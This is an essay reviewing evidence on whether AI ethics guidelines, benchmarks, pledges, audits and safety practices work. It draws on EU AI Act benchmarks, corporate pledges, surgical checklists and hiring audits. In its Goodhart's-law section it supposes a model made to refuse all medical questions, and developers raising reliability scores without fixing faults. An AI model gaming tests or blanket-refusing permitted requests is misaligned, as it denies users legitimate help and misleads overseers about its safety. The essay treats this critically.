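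The system can help by showing when it is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues measure this through calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has mostly improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones.

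*Humanity's First Exam* measured how often models expressed doubt when they were wrong, but not when they were right. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that an AI judge examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Without the same figures for correct answers, these results don't show whether the doubts were informative, because a model that unhelpfully hedged on every answer would also score highly.

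### An attempt to turn the AI Act into benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, researchers in Zurich and Sofia tried to turn several legal principles into measurements (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024). They started from the principles in Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, which come from the expert group's 2019 guidelines. They left out accountability because the Act mentions it without defining it. They looked for technical requirements under each of the other six principles, chose existing benchmarks for those requirements and ran the benchmarks on 12 language models.

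| Principle | What they tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing | They found no technical requirement that applied to a model on its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | Answers to misspelled and reworded questions; resistance to attacks | No test of corrigibility, or how easily people can correct or reverse a result |
| Privacy and data governance | Whether the model had memorised personal data or copyrighted books | Every model got a perfect score for personal data, because the test could not detect memorisation in any of them |
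| Transparency | General abilities; calibration; whether the model admits to being an AI | No test of explainability; every model scored zero on marking its text as AI-generated |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Stereotypes; whether changing a person's sex changes the model's judgement of their income | Only two benchmarks for discrimination, each with its own idea of fairness |
| Social and environmental well-being | Toxic text; a form for reporting energy use | No test of long-term effects on society or democracy |

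The project worked best where the duty was already specific. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The team therefore wrote 74 situations in which a user might ask whether the model was human, some of them misleading, and counted how often it denied being human. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 1, and anyone could repeat the test. Even so, a website could comply by displaying a notice, whatever the model answers.

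The approach worked least well for the broadest principles. Human oversight depends on the people and procedures around a model, so testing the model alone could not measure it. The team used calibration as a proxy for interpretability, or how well users can make sense of an output. They acknowledged that calibration captures only part of interpretability, a limitation in what Jacobs and Wallach call content validity.

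The privacy result is the most misleading because no model can fail the test, so a perfect score provides no information about how well a model protects privacy. The framework averages the scores, giving each requirement equal weight, so the weak privacy test raises every model's total.

The fourth step, the threshold, is missing altogether. Guldimann and colleagues did not decide what score would be good enough, because they thought official standards should settle this, so they could not tell from the scores whether a model complied with the Act. They did conclude that none of the 12 models complied fully, but mainly because developers had published too little about how they trained the models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the gaps in the method do not depend on which models are tested.

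A newer project by the non-profit Aithos does judge whether models break the law. Mitchell (2026), in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says*, reports that Aithos tested 12 models in 10 scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act, including unlawful manipulation and psychological profiling. All 12 failed core checks, and Aithos judged that some broke the law in up to 93% of tests. Such scenarios can expose serious problems, but no court has ruled that these responses were illegal, and passing 10 scenarios would not show that a model complies with two long and complicated laws.

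### When a measure becomes a target

A good measure can stop being good once people have a reason to improve their score, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American school districts that used students' test results to decide which teachers to keep. Some teachers responded by "teaching to the test" instead of offering a broader education, and schools manipulated their scores, so the results became a worse sign of good teaching.

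AI companies could do the same. A developer that has to keep its rate of harmful answers below a threshold could make the model refuse any question that mentions medicine instead of making it safer. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer and would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, giving a false sense of security.

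Evaluators can make tests harder to game in several ways. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions so that developers could not train models on the answers to the rest. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of each task, for example by renaming the fields in a database. A regulator can also pair measures that tend to trade off, such as harmful answers and needless refusals, so that a developer cannot improve one by worsening the other without anyone noticing.

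These precautions protect the measurements but don't address what gets measured. If a law rewarded companies for high scores on COMPL-AI, they would have a strong reason to work on robustness but none to work on explainability. Even if every test were impossible to cheat, some developers would probably neglect qualities that nobody measures.

### Measuring outcomes in a real clinic

The effects of AI can still be measured. One of the best examples is a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other, AI software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

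The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Some of these are tumours that the screening missed, so their rate is close to what patients care about. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group, 12% lower than the 1.76 in the standard group.

That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But the researchers aimed to show that AI was not much worse, and the whole interval fell below the 20% increase they had decided in advance would be acceptable. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that the AI cut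 radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial included all four steps described earlier. The concept was good screening, the definition and indicator were based on cancers that anyone can count, and the researchers set the threshold before seeing the results. Random assignment made the two groups alike in other respects, so the comparison is much stronger than in a before-and-after study. Rare outcomes, however, require a lot of data. Even with almost 106,000 women in the trial, the two groups differed by only about 11 interval cancers, too few to establish whether AI reduces them.

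However, the trial tested a single product. All the women in the AI group had their X-rays read with the help of the same software, so whatever its developers did about audit trails, bias tests or review boards was the same for all of them. The good results therefore cannot show whether Shneiderman's fifteen practices help, regardless of how many the developers followed. To test a guideline, researchers would have to compare systems whose developers followed it with similar systems whose developers did not.

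## Do codes, guidelines and pledges change what developers and companies do?

Researchers can test whether a guideline works by comparing the decisions of developers who have just read a code of ethics with those of developers who haven't. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and found no significant difference.

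### An experiment with the ACM code

The 63 students in the experiment came from a third-year software engineering course, and the 105 professionals were American developers with at least five years' experience. All of them imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A random group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

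All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, seven adapted from questions on a programmers' forum and four from an earlier study. In one, a developer with unfinished work could copy the company's data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups on each dilemma with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the answers and doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. After they corrected for running many tests, no difference was significant for either students or professionals. The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of the others. Across 11 dilemmas, chance would produce at least one gap that large roughly a quarter of the time.

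The experiment was a narrower test than the paper's title suggests, because the control group had also just read that their company cared about ethics. It compared a specific code with a general reminder, so it may have shown that the details of the code add little, rather than that ethical messages have no effect.

Some dilemmas also left little room for the code to improve students' answers. In one, 32 of the 34 students who did not see the code said they would stay late instead of taking the data home.

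Other dilemmas left room for the code to change answers, but the groups were too small to detect a moderate effect. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 43% of those who saw the code were willing to write software to cheat a test, compared with 38% of those who did not see it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points lower among those who saw the code to 24 points higher. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a worthwhile effect, such as the code stopping one developer in ten from cheating.

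The answers were also hypothetical, and participants had seen the code for only a few minutes. An engineer whose manager asks for something dishonest might use a code as a reason to refuse, but the experiment didn't put anyone in that situation.

Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more than reading the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen afterwards would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (*p* = 0.013). A story about a real disaster may well persuade people more than a principle does, which would support Shneiderman's advice to publish reports of failures. But the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways, such as how much they care about the environment. Researchers could test this by showing the story to a random half of the students.

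### Why studies of business codes disagree

The experiment was a variation on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect, though other experiments on codes have found significant effects. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 studies of codes that companies write for their own staff. Of these, 35% found that the code was effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. Kaptein had a professional interest in codes, having helped more than 40 companies write theirs as a director at the accounting firm KPMG, but these results are not especially favorable to codes.

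The findings differ partly because the studies used different kinds of control group. In a 1979 experiment, 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Those given a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those given a letter that didn't mention ethics. McNamara and colleagues' control group, by contrast, did receive an ethical message. The two results are therefore compatible, because an ethical message may help while a detailed code adds little to it.

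Researchers also differ in what they expect a code to do. Some looked for less fraud or child labour, and others for a better corporate reputation. In 61% of the studies, researchers relied on people's perceptions of what happened at work.

Counting studies for and against is crude because it gives a survey of 50 people the same weight as one of 2,000. A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects and usually gives larger studies more weight. In a meta-analysis titled *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, Schell-Busey (2009) found that codes had a positive, significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) separated having a code from enforcing it in another meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. They found fewer unethical choices where companies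 enforced their codes, but no detectable effect from merely having one after controlling for other features of the organisation.

The two meta-analyses therefore agree about enforcement but disagree about codes alone. A survey of 2,390 American employees in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) suggests a reason for the disagreement. Kaptein asked employees whether their organisation had a code and how often they had seen misconduct, such as lying to customers or sexual harassment, in the past year. He then added other factors to the analysis one at a time. In the table, a negative number means that employees at organisations with a code saw less misconduct.

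| Factors in the analysis | Link between having a code and misconduct | Variation in misconduct explained |
|---|---|---|
| The code, plus the employee's age, sex, workplace and rank | −0.14 | 2% |
| Also how often the company communicates about the code | −0.11 | 5% |
| Also how clear and useful that communication is | −0.01 (not significant) | 16% |
| Also how many issues the code covers | 0.00 (not significant) | 18% |
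| Also how well managers support the code | +0.05 | 31% |

Having a code looks modestly helpful in the first row, but the link disappears by the third, probably because companies with codes also tend to communicate better and have better managers. A meta-analysis that pools simple comparisons would attribute all of the apparent benefit to the code, while one that adjusts for the rest of the organisation would attribute almost none of it to the code.

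The adjusted figure is fairer if a code has no influence on managers. But if managers behave better because the company adopted a code, adjusting for their behaviour removes part of the code's effect. Telling these two cases apart would require data on the same companies before and after they adopted a code.

Good managers may prevent misconduct, but the last row doesn't establish that they do, because the same employees rated their managers and reported the misconduct. One question was whether managers "would never authorize unethical or illegal conduct to meet business goals". An employee who had just watched a manager falsify the accounts would be unlikely to say yes, so the two measures partly overlap. Companies may also adopt codes because they already have a problem with misconduct, and employees who know the code may recognise more of it. Either could explain why the number in the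 last row is positive.

Kaptein also found that when senior and local managers both did little to support the code, neither its content nor the communication about it was significantly linked to misconduct. After he adjusted for other factors, more frequent memos, posters and training sessions were associated with slightly more misconduct. Support from local managers was about twice as strongly linked to misconduct levels as support from senior managers. Shneiderman asks leaders to restate their commitment to safety often, but a developer's immediate boss may matter more.

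An unsupported code of ethics can have little effect, as Enron's case shows. Schell-Busey recounts that before the energy company collapsed, its directors waived parts of its code so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company. In 2002, Congress responded by requiring public companies to disclose whether they have a code and whether they have waived it for senior managers.

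All this evidence concerns ordinary business misconduct, and AI guidelines have a somewhat different job. A developer who trains a medical system on data from one unusual hospital may not realise there is a problem, whereas a salesperson who pays a bribe usually knows it's wrong. A guideline could therefore help the developer simply by pointing out the problem.

### What AI developers report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI commercially, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that in many studies from before 2023, developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their own work, but in later studies most had. The best evidence for this change comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, because other comparisons over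 time rely on different samples. Those interviewed said people around them had come to treat AI ethics as an important issue.

Companies have also created specialised jobs in responsible AI, and some now test for bias routinely. In early studies, such tests often began with one worried employee or an informal chat between colleagues. Developers have started using free software for measuring fairness that many had never heard of a few years earlier. Some who used Google's People + AI Guidebook, which gives practical advice on designing human-centred AI, said it revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is encouraging for guidelines like Shneiderman's, although it relies on the developers' own accounts.

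The problems are just as well documented. More than 120 of the studies report that people lack the expertise or training to do this work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it less priority than other AI development. More than 100 describe tools and guidelines as too general for the task.

A good practice can be useless when developers are poorly trained. Some developers tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails because software can infer sex from other information, such as job history. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Both groups could truthfully tell an auditor that they had addressed bias.

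The review counts studies that report a difficulty, so its figure of 120 out of 161 for lack of training doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies have the problem. Researchers often choose to study difficulties, and the review counts a study whether two interviewees mention the difficulty or twenty do. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments.

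Interviews can help explain why a team skipped a test or ignored a checklist, but they can't establish that a guideline changed what the team did, because too many other things influenced developers in the same years. European developers often traced their awareness to the GDPR, while news coverage and company policies played a part elsewhere. Developers have also learned which answers sound responsible. Even if guidelines did change their habits, users would benefit only if the resulting systems were better, and few interviews could show that.

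Deng and colleagues limited the review to studies of AI work that collected evidence from industry practitioners. This excluded purely technical tests of fairness tools and studies of software in general, such as the ACM experiment. Little of the evidence covers generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the nine authors were at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. That gives them expertise, but also a stake in how the field and their employer's industry appear. They are still quite critical of companies, and they published a database of the studies that others can check.

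A small study of one startup helps explain which requirements developers take seriously. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) turned parts of the EU AI Act into 14 requirements and held a 90-minute workshop on them with eight members of the development team. The participants placed each requirement on a chart by impact and effort. They rated logging as high-impact because it would help them find faults. In the past, they had to rely on incomplete descriptions when customers reported errors. The company later installed a logging system. The participants placed technical documentation and formal risk management in a corner of the chart called the "Money Pit" because they thought these mainly served auditors.

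Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so the participants may have judged the exercise more kindly than they would have if a stranger had run it. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and money. If other teams feel the same way, audit trails should be among the easier of Shneiderman's practices to introduce. Outside oversight will be harder, since auditors rely on the documentation these developers valued least.

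### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) disagree with researchers' common description of such problems as a "gap" between principles and what developers do. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a preprint from November, they argue that people work out what a principle means while building the system, often through decisions that seem purely technical. Talk of a gap, in their view, implies that people first settle what the principle requires and then succeed or fail in carrying it out. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that Ruster and Davis reached a similar view in 2025 after studying three AI startups.

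Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems to combat human trafficking. The researchers chose this field because people in it tend to care strongly about their cause, so a lack of commitment could not easily explain why they behaved differently.

Their interviewees nonetheless had very different ideas of privacy. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses and includes a button for leaving quickly. Another, an investigator, took care to protect the data he or she held, but believed that when people are being exploited "they have no right to privacy". Both could sincerely endorse a guideline that said "respect privacy".

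The interviews suggest four points at which an ethical concern can get lost:

- Nobody notices it. When the interviewers asked one investigator whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, the investigator had little to say.
- People notice it but put something else first. Someone who assesses risks in supply chains said that "we still need to drive revenue first".
- People want to act but can't. A researcher building a tool to detect forced labour wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship provided no money or contacts for this.
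- They build something that doesn't last. Some tools ended when the staff who ran them left.

This division is helpful because each point needs a different remedy. Ethics training might help with the first, but not the researcher without money. However, the evidence is limited to what 14 people said about their work. The interviewers did not observe that work or speak to trafficking survivors.

The argument also doesn't get rid of the gap entirely, since the four places where concerns disappear look rather like gaps themselves. The older picture works well for precise promises, such as a company's promise to pay outsiders who find flaws in its models, because the company either has such a scheme or doesn't. But the older picture works badly for a word like "privacy", which these interviewees understood in very different ways.

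### Scoring companies on their White House pledges

Sixteen AI companies made the same eight commitments to the White House, which allowed researchers to measure such a gap. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Unlike the safety frameworks that California now makes binding, these pledges carried no penalty if broken. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public evidence that each company had met each indicator by the end of 2024, making 480 judgements in all.

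The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither could pass automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
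| Research on risks to society | 55% | Includes vague items such as "protect children" |
| Sharing safety information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the item on sharing with government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
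| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero for security in their summary, which produces the 17%, but full marks in their detailed results. The security figure is low either way, and correcting the error would change the overall average by less than one point.

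A score of zero for security means that a company had published no adequate evidence of its security, which may still have been good. The researchers counted only what companies had published themselves, but only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights from theft. A zero is therefore a fair reason to criticise a company's accountability, but weak evidence that it broke its word.

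A pass can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A yes-or-no item can't reflect both facts.

The wording of the pledges made scoring difficult. Two researchers judged every item separately and at first agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. They called this substantial agreement, but companies passed about half the items, and two people passing items at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect, about the same as that of the experts who reviewed language model benchmarks. They wrote more specific criteria as disagreements arose, and the whole team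 settled the remaining cases by discussion. The published criteria should make a second scoring more consistent, and they also show how much the White House had left undecided.

It is even harder to tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' businesses already suited the commitments better. This is plausible because companies have commercial reasons to describe their models' abilities, for example, and would surely have done so without the pledges.

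A single score for each company can't separate what it did because of the pledge from what it would have done anyway. Researchers could partly separate the two by using archived web pages to score the same companies before July 2023, along with similar companies that never signed. Mistral and xAI, for instance, did not join the White House pledges, though both signed different commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Suppose that by then the signatories' average had risen from 30% to 50%, and the others' from 30% to 45%. The pledge would account for about 5 points of the 20-point improvement, and perhaps less, since companies that choose to sign may have been planning to improve already.

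## Do safety culture, audits and certificates reduce harm?

Hospitals, airlines and factories have used several of Shneiderman's practices for decades, and researchers there can count deaths or measure pollution. This evidence is stronger than any available on AI pledges. Audits can reduce harm, especially when companies don't choose their own auditors. Certificates that companies buy can be worse than useless. The effects of safety culture and checklists depend heavily on how people put them into practice.

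### Safety culture in hospitals

Shneiderman supports his case for safety culture with a 2016 study by Berry and colleagues, *Improved Safety Culture and Teamwork Climate Are Associated With Decreases in Patient Harm*. After a children's hospital system in Ohio began a campaign against preventable harm, staff rated safety and teamwork more favorably on a questionnaire, while harm and deaths fell.

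Berry and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so they were right to write "associated" in their title. A safety campaign can also change medical routines, which may protect patients whatever the staff think of their workplace. Staff probably think better of a hospital where fewer children come to harm, so the improvement in safety could partly explain the improvement in attitudes.

Comparisons across many hospitals provide a little evidence on whether safety culture reduces harm. The review *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* includes a 2019 study by Odell of 871 staff at 49 American hospitals. Hospitals with higher culture scores had fewer complications after surgery, but not significantly fewer deaths or readmissions. The scores were rough because they came from an average of about 18 staff per hospital.

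In Saudi Arabia, hospitals with better average safety culture scores reported fewer deaths from serious incidents, according to *The relationships between patient safety culture and sentinel events among hospitals*. The correlation was −0.27, so culture accounted for about 7% of the variation. The number of beds correlated more strongly with deaths (0.37), presumably because large hospitals treat more patients. If smaller hospitals also have better culture scores, some of the apparent benefit of culture is due to size.

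These studies make it plausible that safety culture matters. A similar study of AI companies would be hard to run. Many hospitals record deaths and complications using shared definitions, but AI developers don't record harms this way, so a researcher could survey their staff but would have no comparable results to match with the answers.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist allows a better test because it is a specific practice that hospitals adopted on a known date. Under its 19 items, the team confirms the patient's identity and the planned operation before the first cut, for example, and a nurse confirms the count of sponges and instruments before the patient leaves the operating room.

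*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% after eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical checklist. *Surgical checklists*, an article on how staff use the checklist, describes evaluations of its effects as "overwhelmingly positive".

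The patient safety agency for England and Wales told all hospitals to adopt a surgical safety checklist by February 2010 (*WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*), and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on their use of one that July. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after, and found no significant improvement.

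Other results are mixed too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study by Sewell and an American study by Tillman that found little overall change. Haugen and colleagues (2015) found a large drop in complications in a randomised trial that introduced the checklist at different times in different departments of two Norwegian hospitals.

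| Study | Patients or operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 7,688 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Sewell, United Kingdom | 965 | 1.9% to 1.6% (not significant) | 8.5% to 7.6% (not significant) |
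| Tillman, United States | 6,935 | 0.9% to 1.0% (not significant) | Wound infections only: 3.1% to 3.0% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 4,475 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

Tillman found that infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. But the study looked at seven kinds of surgery, and chance alone would produce at least one "significant" change among them about 30% of the time.

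Ontario gained so little partly because its patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so deaths clearly did not fall by anything like 47%. Three months may also have been too short for surgical teams to change their habits.

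Some of the original gain may have had other causes. Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and staff may take more care when they know that researchers are counting complications. But the Norwegian trial is good evidence that the checklist can reduce complications, so differences in how people used it probably matter more. The first eight hospitals had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers helped them introduce the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, yet outcomes barely changed. Compliance was a process measure, and a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without the surgeon taking part.

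Scotland had better results with a national programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 2019 study by Ramsay of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% reduction in surgical deaths. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals introduced the checklist and by 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so general progress in medicine is unlikely to explain the change. The checklist was only one part of Scotland's national safety strategy, and Ramsay could not separate its effect from that of the other parts.

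A regulator can require an AI company to hold monthly review meetings or test for bias, and an inspector can confirm that it did. Ontario's experience suggests that requiring and confirming a practice may do little for the people it is supposed to protect. Similarly, evidence suggests that codes of ethics achieve little in companies whose managers don't support them.

### Incident reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an unclear instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

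NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. It runs the system for the FAA because pilots might hesitate to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports, and NASA's staff alert the FAA and airlines to hazards they find in them.

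This is good evidence that reporting uncovers dangers. It is harder to show how many crashes reporting prevented, because flying became much safer over the same decades in which aircraft, radar and training also improved.

The number of reports can't show whether harm has fallen either. NASA warns that its reports are not a random sample and do not show how often a problem occurs. British hospitals reported 135,247 surgical incidents in the year to March 2008, but a higher figure the next year might only have meant that staff were reporting more honestly. A better measure would be an outcome that people can't easily leave out, such as deaths within 30 days of an operation.

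AI incident counts have the same problem. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* gives 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before, using a public database whose editors rely heavily on news stories. By then, many more people were using AI and journalists were paying it more attention. The database can still show developers what kinds of failure to look for, but it contains few near misses like United's because they rarely make the news. California's reporting law also leaves out most near misses, and the state's first public summary of reports is not due until 2027.

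### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditing comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But many plants paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

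Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- A second team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
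- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the second team's earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not due to hiring better people.

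The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the variation between readings. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Few studies of auditing trace the effects of auditors' incentives through to pollution itself.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An emissions audit produces a number that a second team can check against a legal limit. A second team could check an AI audit the same way if it measured how often hiring software selects women, but not if it judged whether human oversight is "effective". Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, whereas an honest AI audit may change little if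 nobody can act on it.

Still, the experiment is evidence against the usual arrangement, in which the audited company picks and pays its auditor. It also counts against Shneiderman's proposal that accounting firms review AI projects, unless someone other than the developer picks and pays the firms. This will matter in Illinois, where large developers will need yearly audits from 2028.

### Naming companies in public

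Auditors can sometimes get companies to change products without a regulator's help. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii identified the sex of people in photographs. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers had privately sent the companies the results about two months before naming them publicly.

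Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

The timing suggests that the publicity worked, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

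It is also unclear how far the improvement extended. The companies could not train on the test photographs because they did not have them, but they knew which groups and task the audit covered. A 2019 government study tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the software, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

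IBM's own figures show why outsiders should do the measuring. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while the second audit found 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

Shneiderman's claim that campaigners reduced bias in face recognition rests on this evidence, which supports it for the products and task the researchers tested. Public audits like this need a product that outsiders can buy and test, but a job applicant can't run an employer's hiring software on 1,000 photographs or CVs.

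### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote to get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

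In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover it because their recruiters give more weight to other factors. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

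Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and had found 116 by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Most reported results that satisfy the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. If software selects 50% of men, for example, it should select at least 40% of women, which is four-fifths of the men's rate. New York's law doesn't require employers to meet this or any other threshold.

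The good results may be misleading, because an employer with bad results has a strong reason to keep them private. Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose an audit covers 400 men and 400 women, and the software selected 200 of the men and 168 of the women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, which passes. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If they were 100 men and 100 women, and the software selected 60 of the men and 20 of the women, the true figure is 72%, which fails. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make the difference between passing and failing.

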